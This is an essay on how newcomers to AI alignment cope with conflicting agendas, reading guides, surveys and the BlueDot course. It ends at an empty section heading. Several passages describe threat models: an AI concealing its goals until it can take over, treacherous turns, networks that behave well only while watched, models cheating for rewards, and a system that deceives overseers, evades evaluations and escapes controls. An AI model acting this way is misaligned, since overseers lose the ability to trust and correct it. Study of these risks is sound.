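# How newcomers to AI alignment cope with conflicting descriptions of the problem

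## Why newcomers find several descriptions of the alignment problem

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, and how to keep very capable systems from pursuing ends that people would reject. The phrase came into use around 2016 among researchers thinking about machines well beyond those of the day. People have since applied it to chatbots, recommender systems and much else, and its meaning has loosened. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) examine what people who use the term want to align, and with what, and identify three ideals. Under task reliability, an AI system is aligned if it competently does what its developers want. Under social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its use creates or worsens a bad social trend, as when a recommender maximises clicks and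 leaves its users addicted. Under takeover avoidance, the concern is a future system that optimises for something people do not want and conceals this until nobody can stop it.

These ideals can conflict in practice. If a laboratory gets its language model to make things up less often, researchers worried about misinformation will be pleased, but those worried about AI takeover may object, because the change makes the model more competent and they see competence as the source of danger. Jha and colleagues attribute this conflict to differing threat models, which are specific accounts of how an AI system could cause serious harm. They make a conceptual argument, using examples to show that the ideals can conflict, and leave it to later work to measure how often they do.

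Alignment training programmes grew up mainly around avoiding AI takeover, but even newcomers who already share that concern find several agendas. An agenda is a line of research with its own account of what the alignment problem is and how to make progress on it. Its problem statement describes what could go wrong with AI and what would count as solving the problem.

### Theory first or experiment first

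For a researcher in agent foundations, the branch of alignment that looks for a mathematical account of agents and their goals, the core difficulty is that nobody yet has the necessary concepts. Before anyone can check whether a machine has a dangerous goal, someone has to define what it means for a physical system to have a goal. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short statement by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, presents many of the group's problems as "deconfusion" or as finding definitions.

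Experimentalists start from the models that exist. Evan Hubinger, one of 17 specialists McLean (2024) interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, said, "Now, I think the best work to do is all empirical." He argued that theory was the best researchers could do when they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, and that good experiments became much easier as the models got smarter. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another interviewee, was more critical of theory. He thought the theory-only projects of the past had not worked that well and expected the current ones to go the same way.

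Neither theorists nor experimentalists have an official syllabus, but one can infer from their daily work what each would have a beginner learn first. Theorists would start with the mathematics of probability, logic, decision theory and computability, then move on to idealised models of agency such as AIXI, a definition of a perfectly rational learner that no real computer could run. Experimentalists would start with programming and machine learning, including how to train a neural network, how a transformer (the design behind current language models) works, and how to build a test that catches a model misbehaving. Some linear algebra and probability would be useful for both, but little else would, so a person who spends a year on one plan is still close to the start of the other.

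The two beginners would also read different people in different places. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a community site for alignment research, and 707 preprints. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm to sort these lists into five groups. Work in the group they labelled "alignment foundations" tended to appear on the forum, while work in "tool alignment", which includes language models, tended to appear as preprints. The two groups share none of their five most prolific authors. The grouping is rough, because Kirchner and colleagues settled on five groups partly by judgement, and two papers in the same group may belong to quite different agendas.

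Researchers disagree about method partly because they disagree about whether dangerous AI systems will resemble current ones. If the systems are similar, experiments on current models are close to experiments on the dangerous ones, but otherwise the results may not carry over. Of the people McLean spoke to, seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up, modified large language model like GPT-4, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven added that researchers should concentrate on the current kind of system however likely it is to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can study a system that does not exist yet. Someone who accepts that argument can keep experimenting on current models even if they doubt the forecast, so better forecasts alone may not settle the dispute.

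### A field without a textbook

Researchers often call alignment pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm, roughly, is an achievement so convincing that a whole field takes it as the model for further work. Kuhn's first example of a field without one is the study of light before Newton. Writers on optics had no common body of belief to take for granted, so each "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations" and chose his supporting experiments more or less freely. In their books, they responded to rival schools as much as they tried to explain nature.

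Kuhn's fuller example is electricity. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of it as important experimenters. One school took attraction as fundamental and treated repulsion as a side effect. Another treated the two as equally fundamental, and a third thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Each school had trouble explaining effects that another explained well. Benjamin Franklin's theory then explained nearly all of them, and within a few decades electricians could take the foundations of their subject for granted. After that, a textbook could cover the foundations and a researcher could begin "where it leaves off".

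A beginner in chemistry can learn the field's foundations from a textbook, but a beginner in alignment has to choose between foundations, or build some, before knowing enough to do either well. The lack of a shared foundation can also affect which work people end up doing. Kuhn wrote that without a paradigm, every fact that might matter seems equally relevant, and early investigators mostly gather the data that "lie ready to hand".

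Kuhn thought the early schools of electrical research did useful work. Researchers who believed electricity was a fluid had the idea of bottling it, which led to the Leyden jar, even though their theory could barely account for the known effects. Explaining the jar later did more than anything else to win acceptance for Franklin's theory. Kirchner and colleagues likewise suggest that the exploratory state of alignment might be a strength, because it keeps the field from settling on an approach too early. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon on what electricians gained from a shared theory: "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." If Bacon was right, a beginner might do better to commit early to a doubtful agenda than to spend a year surveying all of them.

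### What experienced researchers disagree about

McLean's interviews suggest that the confusion persists with experience. He held them between March 2023 and February 2024 while working for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. He asked how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, which research direction would reduce the risk most, and what its theory of change was, meaning the steps by which the research is supposed to reduce that risk.

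He also asked people to answer as far as possible from an inside view, one they could defend with their own model and arguments. (Forecasters use the phrase to mean a prediction from the details of a case instead of from the record of similar cases.) The opposite is deference, holding a view mainly because people one trusts hold it. The seventeen people's answers probably varied more than they would have if he had asked for all-things-considered views, which also give weight to other people's opinions.

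Seven people accepted to some degree the account of what will go wrong in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two rejected it. Alex Turner, one of the two, argued that language models had proved good at understanding requests, so the evidence no longer supported fears of an AI that misreads every instruction. He argued that if an AI did take over, it would be because a human had told it to. Nora Belrose put the probability of takeover at around 1% and of permanent, extreme inequality of wealth and power at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield worried about AI systems that cannot follow social and legal rules. She also worried that trust in banks and courts might collapse once such systems run them. Four people leaned strongly towards the view that events would be too complicated for any simple story to describe.

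The most popular choice of what to work on was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks' behaviour by studying their internal computations. Six people favoured it and two spoke against it. Four favoured black-box evaluations, which test a model's outward behaviour, and four favoured governance research. Hubinger considered interpretability the only way to rule out deception by an AI system. Ajeya Cotra thought black-box evaluations "could get up to 85% of what we need". She thought nobody was making much progress on interpretability and there might not be time to do so.

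McLean counted only the people who raised a point, so if seven accepted a claim, the other ten did not necessarily reject it. He chose interviewees partly for diversity of opinion, which accounts for some of the spread in their views. The most important gap here is that nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the best-known home of theoretical alignment work, while nine of the seventeen interviewees complained that the field relied too heavily on abstract argument. The interviews are good evidence that experienced people disagree, but they are a poor guide to how many hold each view.

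Later surveys show that the gap has not closed, but they used different questions, so they cannot show whether it has narrowed. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024), alignment researchers generally doubted that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Yet they accurately predicted how the research community as a whole would rate different research directions, which suggests that people in the field know one another's opinions and disagree anyway.

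The following winter, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. Nine of the fifteen most promising areas concerned evaluation, detection or monitoring. Theoretical areas clustered at the bottom, and ratings of several foundational areas varied widely, especially on whether anyone could make progress in them. The survey's terms favoured the experimental work that its results appear to support. It counted an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring measurable advances, which O'Brien and colleagues admit may handicap slower work. The theory that rated poorly was also mostly theory of machine learning, such as why very large networks generalise, which is not what an agent-foundations researcher works on. The numbers are also small, with the top-ranked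 area's place based on three ratings of importance and four of tractability.

*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), the most recent poll, put disputed statements to readers of an online forum on 30 July, after a panel of 14 researchers had answered them privately. On a question that bears directly on a beginner's choice, 84% of the forum's voters agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel was close to evenly split, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Many of its members specialise in animal welfare or in risks of extreme suffering, so it is a poor stand-in for alignment researchers in general. In its report on the results, *What is the alignment community thinking*, the group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) also suspected that some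 of the disagreement came from people reading the same words differently.

AI experts more broadly disagree even about whether the problem exists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered in rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. Some predicted severe harm from AI pursuing its own goals, while others replied that AI has no true goals.

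### What entry costs

A newcomer can respond to conflicting descriptions by deferring to someone or by trying to form an inside view. Beginners often hear that they should do the second. *My suggestions on beginner steps in AI alignment*, for instance, says it is hard to tell whether the field is growing in the wrong way without inside views on the questions at stake.

With either course, newcomers spend time and money and endure stress between deciding to work on alignment and doing useful work, and some give up. Reading time is the easiest part to measure, though only the reading beyond what any field requires is due to the disagreement. Time lost on a wrong choice is harder to measure, because someone must first judge the agenda, and people disagree about the agendas. One can count how many entrants switch, but a person who switches may have learned something worth the detour. Stress can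 be measured only by asking people. The entrants who give up are the most serious loss and probably the least visible, since people who leave a field seldom stay around to write about why. Reducing one of these losses can also increase another. A month of extra reading may prevent a year on an agenda that the entrant later abandons, or it may discourage the entrant.

### The delay question and the direction question

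Conflicting descriptions of the alignment problem may slow newcomers down. Kirchner and colleagues wrote that a scattered literature and the lack of a unifying paradigm make it difficult for newcomers to find their bearings, but they analyzed the literature and did not follow any newcomers. Testing the claim would require giving conflicting guidance to some newcomers and a single account to other, comparable ones, preferably at random. Researchers could then compare how long each group takes to produce something useful and how many people drop out of each. The judges of usefulness would have to come from more than one research agenda, because judges from a single agenda would favor newcomers who had studied it.

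Conflicting descriptions of the problem may steer newcomers towards the most legible agenda, meaning the one whose tasks, methods and signs of progress an outsider can most quickly understand and check. To test this, a study would need to compare what entrants would choose before they meet the competing accounts with what they choose afterwards. It would also have to record their reasons and the positions open to them, because they might move towards the legible agenda after meeting good arguments for it, or because most of the mentors and jobs are there. O'Brien and colleagues warn of a similar drift. They write that without guidance on priorities, new entrants in particular risk putting their effort into the most visible laboratories or the prevailing paradigms and crowding out less publicised work that might matter more. They gave this warning as a reason for running their survey and did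 not test it.

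## Reading lists and field guides that disagree

Alignment researchers give beginners very different advice about what to study. John Wentworth acknowledges this at the start of his *Study Guide* (2021), and adds that the advice usually correlates with the path each researcher took into the field and the kind of work they do. Wentworth works on theory and wrote the guide for people who want to do the same. He says it largely reflects his own route.

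Neel Nanda's *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (2021) tries to cover the whole field. Nanda had spent a year trying to get into alignment and was confused that some researchers wrote papers on decision theory while others trained language models to summarise text. So he sorted the work by motive. Some people start from a threat model and do whatever would help prevent that threat. Others plan how to build safe AGI (artificial general intelligence), a term Nanda uses as a catch-all for the powerful AI that people worry about. Others choose work that should help in many scenarios, such as interpretability. The rest try to clear up confused concepts or bring in more researchers.

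A newcomer who writes as zeshen published a guide in 2022 while taking part in Refine, a programme that asked newcomers to propose their own agendas. Akash's list of resources for new researchers, last updated in February 2023, points to courses, training programmes, funders and exercises, with little explanation of its own.

| Guide | The problem | Where the reader starts | Assumed background | Rough time |
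|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, December 2021 | What needs doing to make the development of AGI safe | The overview, then linked work on each approach | An introductory book such as *Superintelligence* or *Human Compatible* | 20 minutes for the overview, 2 hours for the longer draft |
| zeshen, 2022 | Aligning a future AI with what humans want, to avoid catastrophe; researchers agree on no fuller description | Definitions, then a history of the field's paradigms | Knowing why people worry about AI | Under half an hour |
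| Akash, updated February 2023 | Left to the recommended readings | AGI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot Impact's introductory course | Little for the course; linear algebra, calculus and machine learning for research | 1 to 4 weeks for the course, then 1 to 2 weeks of solitary research |
| Wentworth, 2021 | Understanding real-world agents, using mathematics from many fields | Programming, data structures, linear algebra | High-school mathematics and science | 2,000 hours or more |

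Only Akash suggests times. The other times are estimates, and those for the two short guides assume a reading speed of about 200 words a minute and exclude the linked material. Wentworth lists about twenty subjects in his technical foundations and the opening part of what he calls an imaginary degree in alignment. At 100 hours each, which is light for a university course, they would fill a year of full-time study. Linear algebra alone took him three textbooks and four courses, counting two in linear systems. But he favours breadth over depth because he thinks a first exposure to a subject brings most of the benefit, so a reader could move faster than he did. He warns that the advice is for people who are not already struggling with a normal course load.

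Theorists disagree about how much background study should come first. MIRI's research guide, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence*, sends readers straight to *Embedded Agency*, an introduction to the institute's own research, and suggests exercises on fixed points for anyone who wants problems to solve. One adviser on conceptual research objected that Wentworth's plan requires too much background before a beginner works on the problem. He recommends that a beginner learn linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms, start posing and solving small problems, and learn the rest as needed. Akash similarly worries that people can easily spend a long time "learning" without trying to do any alignment research.

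Akash also sees a drawback in the course he recommends. Everyone who follows a popular curriculum may end up thinking the same way, which would be especially bad if the people now in the field are all having the same ideas. He gives no evidence that a curriculum has had this effect, but he suggests spending a few weeks on something else, such as writing down naive hypotheses about how to solve alignment or studying one respected researcher's agenda in depth. If he is right, a single standard guide would get newcomers started sooner but narrow what they go on to work on.

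### Inner alignment in four guides

Developers train a neural network by adjusting it until it scores well on an objective they have chosen. If the task is hard enough, the result might itself be an optimiser, a system that looks for ways to reach some goal. Developers would know only that pursuing this goal earned good scores in training. Nanda compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing and produced creatures who want food, status and pleasure. Those wants led to children in the ancestral environment, but often do not now that birth control exists. The inner alignment problem is to make the network's own goal match the objective its developers chose.

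Nanda files this under "treacherous turns", in which an AI pretends to share human goals until it is strong enough to take over. He spends longer on it than on any other threat model because people find it so confusing. When a reader asked about his categories, he replied that he was unsure about separating inner misalignment from power-seeking AI, since the first seemed the most likely way for the second to come about. He added that inner alignment and interpretability excited him most. In his account they are connected because, if many different settings of a network score equally well in training, a researcher has to look inside to tell them apart. Someone who learned the field from Nanda would probably put inner alignment near the centre of it.

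The nearest topic in zeshen's guide is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system carries the wrong goal from its training into new situations. He lists it among the topics researchers studied in one period, next to specification gaming (meeting the letter of an objective while missing its point) and methods for supervising very capable systems. A reader of the guide would take it for one experimental topic among several.

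Wentworth arranges his material by academic subject. His readers would study causality, information theory and game theory long before having to rank the ways AI might fail, and would probably conclude that the urgent need is a theory of agents. Akash doesn't rank inner alignment, so his readers' opinion of it will depend on the course. In the comments beneath his list, one person thought that inner alignment would be much easier if someone could first formalise morality, and another replied that getting a machine to learn human values in full is extremely hard.

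These four readers would have different priorities, but little of what they believed would conflict. The guides differ on where to place inner misalignment and how much time a beginner should spend on it, but none describes it as impossible or harmless.

### Posts that leave their agenda unstated

zeshen recalls being fairly confused when he first read about AI safety, especially by posts on specific ideas or proposals. The people who wrote them relied on assumptions that they did not spell out, and a reader needed to know the research agenda behind a post to supply them. He cleared up much of this by talking to people, particularly during Refine, and then wrote the post that he wished he had had.

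His remedy is mostly to explain the history. Early writers, many of them at MIRI, had in mind a "seed AI", a program of modest ability that becomes far more capable by rewriting its own source code. As deep learning advanced, other researchers came to think that systems much like existing ones might become AGI without any fundamental new insight into intelligence. Paul Christiano called work based on that assumption "prosaic" alignment. More recently, some people have expected AGI to resemble the brain. The older work is still on the same forums as the newer work, so a beginner meets all of it at once.

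Suppose this beginner opens a post on how an AI could keep its goals intact while modifying itself. The question is crucial to a reader who expects a seed AI, but one who knows only language models, which engineers change by training them further, may not see why anyone would ask it. Reading the post more carefully will not help if the assumption behind the question isn't in the post.

zeshen's account is one person's memory, and he tells readers to take his map of the paradigms with a huge grain of salt. But experienced researchers worry about something similar. Among the discussion questions from a December 2025 alignment workshop that appear in Vincent Conitzer's slides, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, one is whether researchers move too easily "between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's LLMs", or large language models. If specialists slide from one to the other without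 saying so, a beginner has little chance of noticing.

### The literature behind the guides

Kirchner and colleagues wrote that the literature is scattered because alignment researchers exchange ideas quickly through forum posts, talks, half-public notes and instant messages as well as papers. They called the lack of a coherent overview a major bottleneck, and noted that earlier catalogues had left out relevant sources and fallen out of date. Besides the posts and preprints they sorted by machine, they gathered 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts, 420 newsletter summaries and 23 books. Output on the forum and the preprint server grew from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022.

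The largest of their five groups was "alignment foundations", with 988 articles. "Value alignment", which concerns finding out what people want and keeping AI systems from acting against it, had 670. "Tool alignment" had 593, and "agent alignment", which concerns systems that act in an environment, had 567. The smallest group was "AI governance", with 383.

The five most prolific authors in foundations have 444 articles to their names, or up to 45% of the group, depending on how many they wrote together. The equivalent figure in tool alignment is at most 13%. A beginner could therefore get a long way into foundations by reading five people, but would also absorb their assumptions. Choosing by author does not keep a reader inside one group, since Stuart Armstrong is among the five most prolific authors in four of the five groups.

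### How many agendas there are

The most thorough attempt at an overview is a series of annual "shallow reviews". The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, began with a complaint that the field had "no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why" and no easy way to find out which projects had died or merely changed their names. Its co-author Gavin recalled people warning him, when he entered the field, that it was pre-paradigmatic. He wrote that they were right, because the live agendas had changed completely in the following five years.

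That edition had about 200 links and grouped the work under four headings: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had about 300 links, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a project of the research group Arb Research, has about 800. In the review's *Methodology*, the reviewers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, so most of the latest increase must come from the other reason they give, that they looked harder. They mention roughly 70 agendas, though a count of the entries gives 74, in seven categories.

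| Category in the 2025 review | Approach | Agendas | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | Understand and control a model's behaviour | 25 | 222 |
| White-box safety | Interpret a model's internals | 14 | 202 |
| Evaluations | Test for capabilities and bad behaviour | 12 | 183 |
| Theory | Develop a scientific understanding of current and future systems | 9 | 65 |
| Multi-agent first | Start from groups of people and AI systems | 6 | 62 |
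| Make AI solve it | Use AI to supervise or explain AI | 5 | 25 |
| Safety by construction | Build systems that come with assurances | 3 | 13 |

The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and warn that they are specialists in almost none of them. At two hours per agenda, a newcomer would need 148 hours, nearly four weeks of full-time work, to reach what the reviewers call a shallow understanding.

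The reviewers treat work as one agenda if it has similar methods, similar aims, or simply the same leaders and collaborators, so the 74 agendas are not 74 rival accounts of the problem. Agendas also vary widely in size. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model by optimising its output. In 2023 they estimated that one person was working on brain-like AGI safety, which looks for the circuitry behind human social instincts.

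For the direction question, the most important caveat comes from the reviewers, who say that they try to include early and hard-to-read work but mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", the kind that someone can already write a paper about. Theory accounts for 8% of the listed outputs, partly because there is little theoretical work and partly because it is hard for reviewers to find and summarise. A beginner cannot tell from the list how much each reason contributes, and may mistake the crowded categories for the important ones.

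The list also contains mistakes. A commenter from AE Studio pointed out that the entry on its work had the right links, but that a language model appeared to have invented all three titles, and that one listed critique did not seem to exist. The reviewers say they used language models only for simple tasks and checked the results closely. The Alignment Journal, another, more recent effort to make judgements in the field easier to see, was open for submissions in autumn 2026. It publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper, so an outsider can learn what specialists thought of it.

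### Which disagreements force a choice

Much of what looks like disagreement between guides comes from vocabulary. Nanda and zeshen each have a section on threat models, but the two sections have almost nothing in common. Nanda lists ways for things to go wrong: a treacherous turn, a world run on measurable targets that miss what people value, and a failure of coordination once many parties have AGI. zeshen treats an account of how AGI gets built as half of a threat model and spends most of his section on that half. The two lists cover different questions and a person could accept both, but a beginner might think one of them had left out the main threats.

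The word "alignment" causes the same trouble. A reader named Mauricio asked Nanda why failures of coordination belonged in an overview of alignment, since they could happen even if every AI did what its user wanted. Nanda replied that he counted any technical work that reduced the risk from powerful AI, and that they might only be disagreeing about semantics. Mauricio agreed. Gavin had wanted the 2023 shallow review to cover only alignment, but he widened its scope to safety before publication because people told him that the narrower scope would exclude most of the work, including evaluations.

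Other guides divide the same work along different lines. The 2025 shallow review replaced "control" and "understanding" with "black-box" and "white-box" as its main division, and describes its categories as specific to that year. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, deliberately sorts work by research area rather than by threat model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* starts with assessing risks and then turns to building trustworthy systems. Someone who knows one of these schemes will need an hour or two to get used to another, but won't have to give up any beliefs.

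The agendas' assumptions do reveal real contradictions. According to Arb Research, the case for iterative alignment assumes that there are "no mesaoptimisers", meaning networks that have become optimisers with goals of their own. The inner alignment problem, as Nanda describes it, is about such networks. A given system either contains such an optimiser or does not, and if it does, rewarding good outputs may teach it only to behave well while people are watching. However, the 2023 review labelled its list of assumptions "imputed", because the reviewers were judging what would have to be true for the method to be enough. A person could reject the assumption and still do the work as one safeguard among several.

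The dispute over whether results from current models will carry over also affects interpretability. Researchers on a small agenda called High-Actuation Spaces argue that tools for reading and steering today's networks will not transfer if later AI runs on a different kind of computation, so anyone who expects such a change has a reason to avoid interpretability. Agendas also disagree about human values. Some try to get an AI to learn what people prefer. Researchers who want to align AI with good human practices and institutions think this is the wrong problem to work on, even with better methods, because values cannot usefully be separated from the practices they belong to.

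Nanda thought four questions lay behind most of the disagreements that affect what people do: whether AGI will resemble current systems, whether capabilities will jump suddenly, how soon AGI will arrive, and how hard alignment is. If AGI is decades away, for example, there is time to clarify concepts and train new researchers, but if it is close, experiments on current systems are more useful. How hard alignment is remains an open question. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

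Newcomers don't always have to resolve a real contradiction before deciding what to work on. Nanda noticed that researchers with very different motives often agree on how to make progress in areas such as interpretability, because the work seems useful under many accounts of the danger. A newcomer who cannot decide between those accounts has a good reason to choose interpretability, apart from how easy it is to understand. This complicates the direction question. If undecided entrants gather in one agenda, they may be avoiding the choice between accounts or sensibly hedging, and a count of where they end up would not distinguish the two.

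### Finding a guide that fits

Having several guides is arguably a benefit, because readers can look for one that suits them. Wentworth says whom his guide is for, so a student who dislikes mathematics can stop after the first paragraph. In *A few thoughts on my self study for alignment research*, a self-taught reader describes picking whichever mathematical topics sounded interesting from Wentworth's guide and MIRI's, without treating either as a syllabus. A commenter on Nanda's overview had already read several well-known books on AI and many shorter pieces, but said he could not have told the different strands apart before reading the overview. People still compile their own guides. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) collected advice, mainly from one-to-one conversations at a conference in Oxford that September, and suggests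 treating it as possibilities to test rather than facts.

The reply works best for people who already know what kind of work they want to do. Others will choose by taste, which may be a fair guide to which mathematics to study first but a poor one to whether AGI will resemble current systems. Beginners also struggle to see what a guide leaves out. Nanda first described three plans for building safe AGI as the most prominent. A reader asked why he had left out corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nanda explained that he had included agendas that he understood well enough to summarise and could connect with at least one researcher and some concrete work. He then changed the text to say that these were the three he knew most about, had seen the most work on and thought most worth a newcomer's time. Without that exchange, a beginner could not have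 known that the selection depended partly on what one person understood.

Guides also stay online after they go out of date. At the top of the long draft behind his overview, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, Nanda now describes it as partly published, otherwise abandoned and "extremely out of date". Akash warns that his list may no longer be current, and one of the programmes on it, Refine, has closed. A reader looking for the guide that fits best may well choose one that describes the field as it was several years ago.

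## One introductory course for everyone: BlueDot Impact

A newcomer who does not want to choose between guides can take a course whose organisers have already chosen the readings. The best-known course began in Cambridge as AGI Safety Fundamentals. In 2022 its organisers set up a non-profit, BlueDot Impact, which now teaches a successor called Technical AI Safety.

### Why a reading group needed a course

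The course grew partly out of a Cambridge reading group on technical safety papers. Many newcomers came, but they could not follow the discussion and did not return. The experienced members kept having to explain the same basic ideas. Dewi Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive, worked with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, to create a course that would prepare people for the group.

In 2020, the usual advice to beginners was to read everything on the Alignment Forum or talk to researchers. The forum mixed important posts with half-finished ideas, and beginners could not tell them apart. Conversations took up researchers' time and put off anyone afraid of asking a basic question. Jamie Bernardi, another of BlueDot's founders, had spent four years getting to the forefront of the field and thought newcomers needed a faster way in.

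Some people already in the field thought a course was unnecessary, because serious newcomers could learn from the original posts and papers, as they had. The founders accepted that anyone willing to learn this way would probably make a good researcher. But they thought that even very capable people lose a lot of time putting together their own curriculum, and may never come across the most important ideas.

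An earlier project, RAISE, had tried to build an alignment course and failed. Its organiser later said the difference was that RAISE wrote its own materials, while Ngo chose the existing ones that would have helped his past self most. When the pandemic began, Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people applied for the second round.

In the version Ngo published in late 2021, participants read for up to about two hours a week and did an exercise. They then met with a facilitator for an hour and a half in groups of four to six, sorted by how much they already knew. The syllabus ended with a project, although BlueDot Impact later said it first tried projects in the March 2023 round. The current course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join a two-hour video call with a facilitator and about eight others. The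 project is now a separate course, and BlueDot Impact gives graduates of the introductory course priority for places.

### What the syllabus gained and lost

The table sets Ngo's syllabus for early 2022 beside the current outline, which appears in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*.

| Topic | Early 2022 | Current course |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning basics | Optional week 0 | Assumed; a separate two-hour course covers them |
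| What AGI is and when it might arrive | Week 1 | No unit; BlueDot recommends its AGI Strategy course first |
| Why AI might go wrong | Weeks 2 and 3 | Unit 1 |
| Filtering training data | None | Unit 2 |
| Learning from human feedback | Week 4 | Unit 2 |
| Supervising AI on tasks that are hard to judge | Week 5 | Unit 2 |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | None | Unit 3 |
| Interpretability | Half of week 6 | Unit 4 |
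| Agent foundations | Half of week 6 | None |
| Limiting the harm from unsafe or misused AI | None | Unit 5 |
| Governance | Week 7 | None; BlueDot teaches it separately |
| Next steps | A project lasting several weeks | Unit 6, ending in a one-page plan |

Participants in the early course read several descriptions of the alignment problem, one after another. They read about inner alignment and outer alignment, the latter being the problem of expressing what people want in the reward a system is trained on. They also read Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would give an AGI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. In week 6 they read MIRI's case for working out the mathematics of agents.

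Today's participants still read about specification gaming and why alignment could be hard. *Unit 1* also has a reading on recent models that cheat to earn their rewards, so some of the evidence now comes from existing systems. But the core reading on what could go wrong has shrunk from about 3 hours 15 minutes to 1 hour 50 minutes. Methods for supervising very capable systems used to get two hours in week 5 and now share a 25-minute reading list with other techniques. The readings on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge, are optional in *Unit 2*.

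Misuse is much more prominent than before. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is for people who want to make AI "aligned, controlled and hard to misuse", whereas Ngo's technical weeks were almost entirely about systems with the wrong goals. Some of the additions reflect changes in the field, since there was much less work on testing and controlling models in 2021.

The most important change for the direction question is in week 6. Ngo assigned an hour of core reading on interpretability and 55 minutes on agent foundations, MIRI's approach. In BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, each had its own unit. The current course has 2 hours 35 minutes of lessons on interpretability and none on agent foundations.

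BlueDot Impact listed topics missing from its October 2024 course, which it said could not cover everything in eight part-time weeks. One was agent foundations, which it wrote "in some ways is the basic science of alignment". It said that the course mostly covered experimental agendas aimed at current kinds of AI, and that nobody knew whether future systems would use similar technology. The list also included research on how multiple AI systems interact, and shard theory, which explains a system's behaviour by many influences that become active in different situations instead of by a single goal.

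One person who wanted to create a course on conceptual alignment still thought it was reasonable to drop agent foundations. If powerful AI is coming soon, slow theoretical work is less urgent, and a week of an introductory course is poorly spent if it leaves much of the group wondering why they are studying the subject. He suggested a separate course for people who already knew the basics. That would suit someone who already suspects theory is worthwhile, but a beginner who has barely heard of agent foundations has little reason to look for one.

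BlueDot changed its account of the field in 2025. OpenAI's o3 model had just done better on tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning than even experts expected, and BlueDot's staff responded by interviewing more than 50 specialists. Some wanted governments to control AI training centrally, while others wanted training to be fully decentralised. BlueDot adopted "defence in depth" instead of choosing between them. This is a principle from nuclear safety and aviation in which several independent safeguards back one another up. The five layers are to prevent the training of dangerous models, detect dangerous abilities, constrain dangerous actions, withstand attacks, and adapt society to AGI. Interpretability falls under detection, and alignment falls under constraint. BlueDot said people should argue about how thick each layer ought to be.

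This makes the field much easier to enter, because rival agendas are treated as parts of a single plan and a newcomer can work on one without deciding whose account of the danger is right. But the layers only back one another up if they fail for different reasons. An AI that could deceive its overseers might pass its evaluations, mislead interpretability researchers and escape its controls all at once. Someone who expects such a system will see the missing theory as a weakness in several layers, and beginners get little chance to consider that view in the current syllabus.

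### What participants took from it

Participants liked having someone choose their readings. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that 63% of those who answered the final survey praised the readings and exercises, and that one called the curated lists extremely helpful because there was so much material. Few went on to the optional readings. More than 20 people rarely ticked off the same one, though others may have read it without doing so. Moving a topic from the core list to the optional one therefore means that most participants won't read about it.

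A single reading changed how one participant in an early round thought about AGI. He had always assumed that an AGI must pursue goals, until a piece by Ngo made him realise that this was not logically necessary. When he saw that a revised syllabus no longer required any reading on the question, he told Ngo, who agreed that the question was important and added one. Ngo could correct the omission quickly once the former participant noticed it, because the syllabus was public.

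The course may also have taught methods better than it taught the problem. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that the session on mechanistic interpretability had the highest-rated readings, even though several participants found them very difficult. The session "What is AI alignment?", which explained what the field was trying to solve, had the lowest ratings. Most participants BlueDot interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques, but participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks. One facilitator thought the techniques did not help people see how to address the fundamental problems. Jones accepted that "What is AI alignment?" was weak and was already changing it, so the finding may not hold for the current course.

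Ratings measure what people enjoyed but don't show what they did afterwards. At least one participant changed direction, a software engineer who writes in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the unit on mechanistic interpretability changed what he was working on. He does not say that interpretability was the easiest option, and a unit can attract people because its arguments are good.

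### Where the 37% figure comes from

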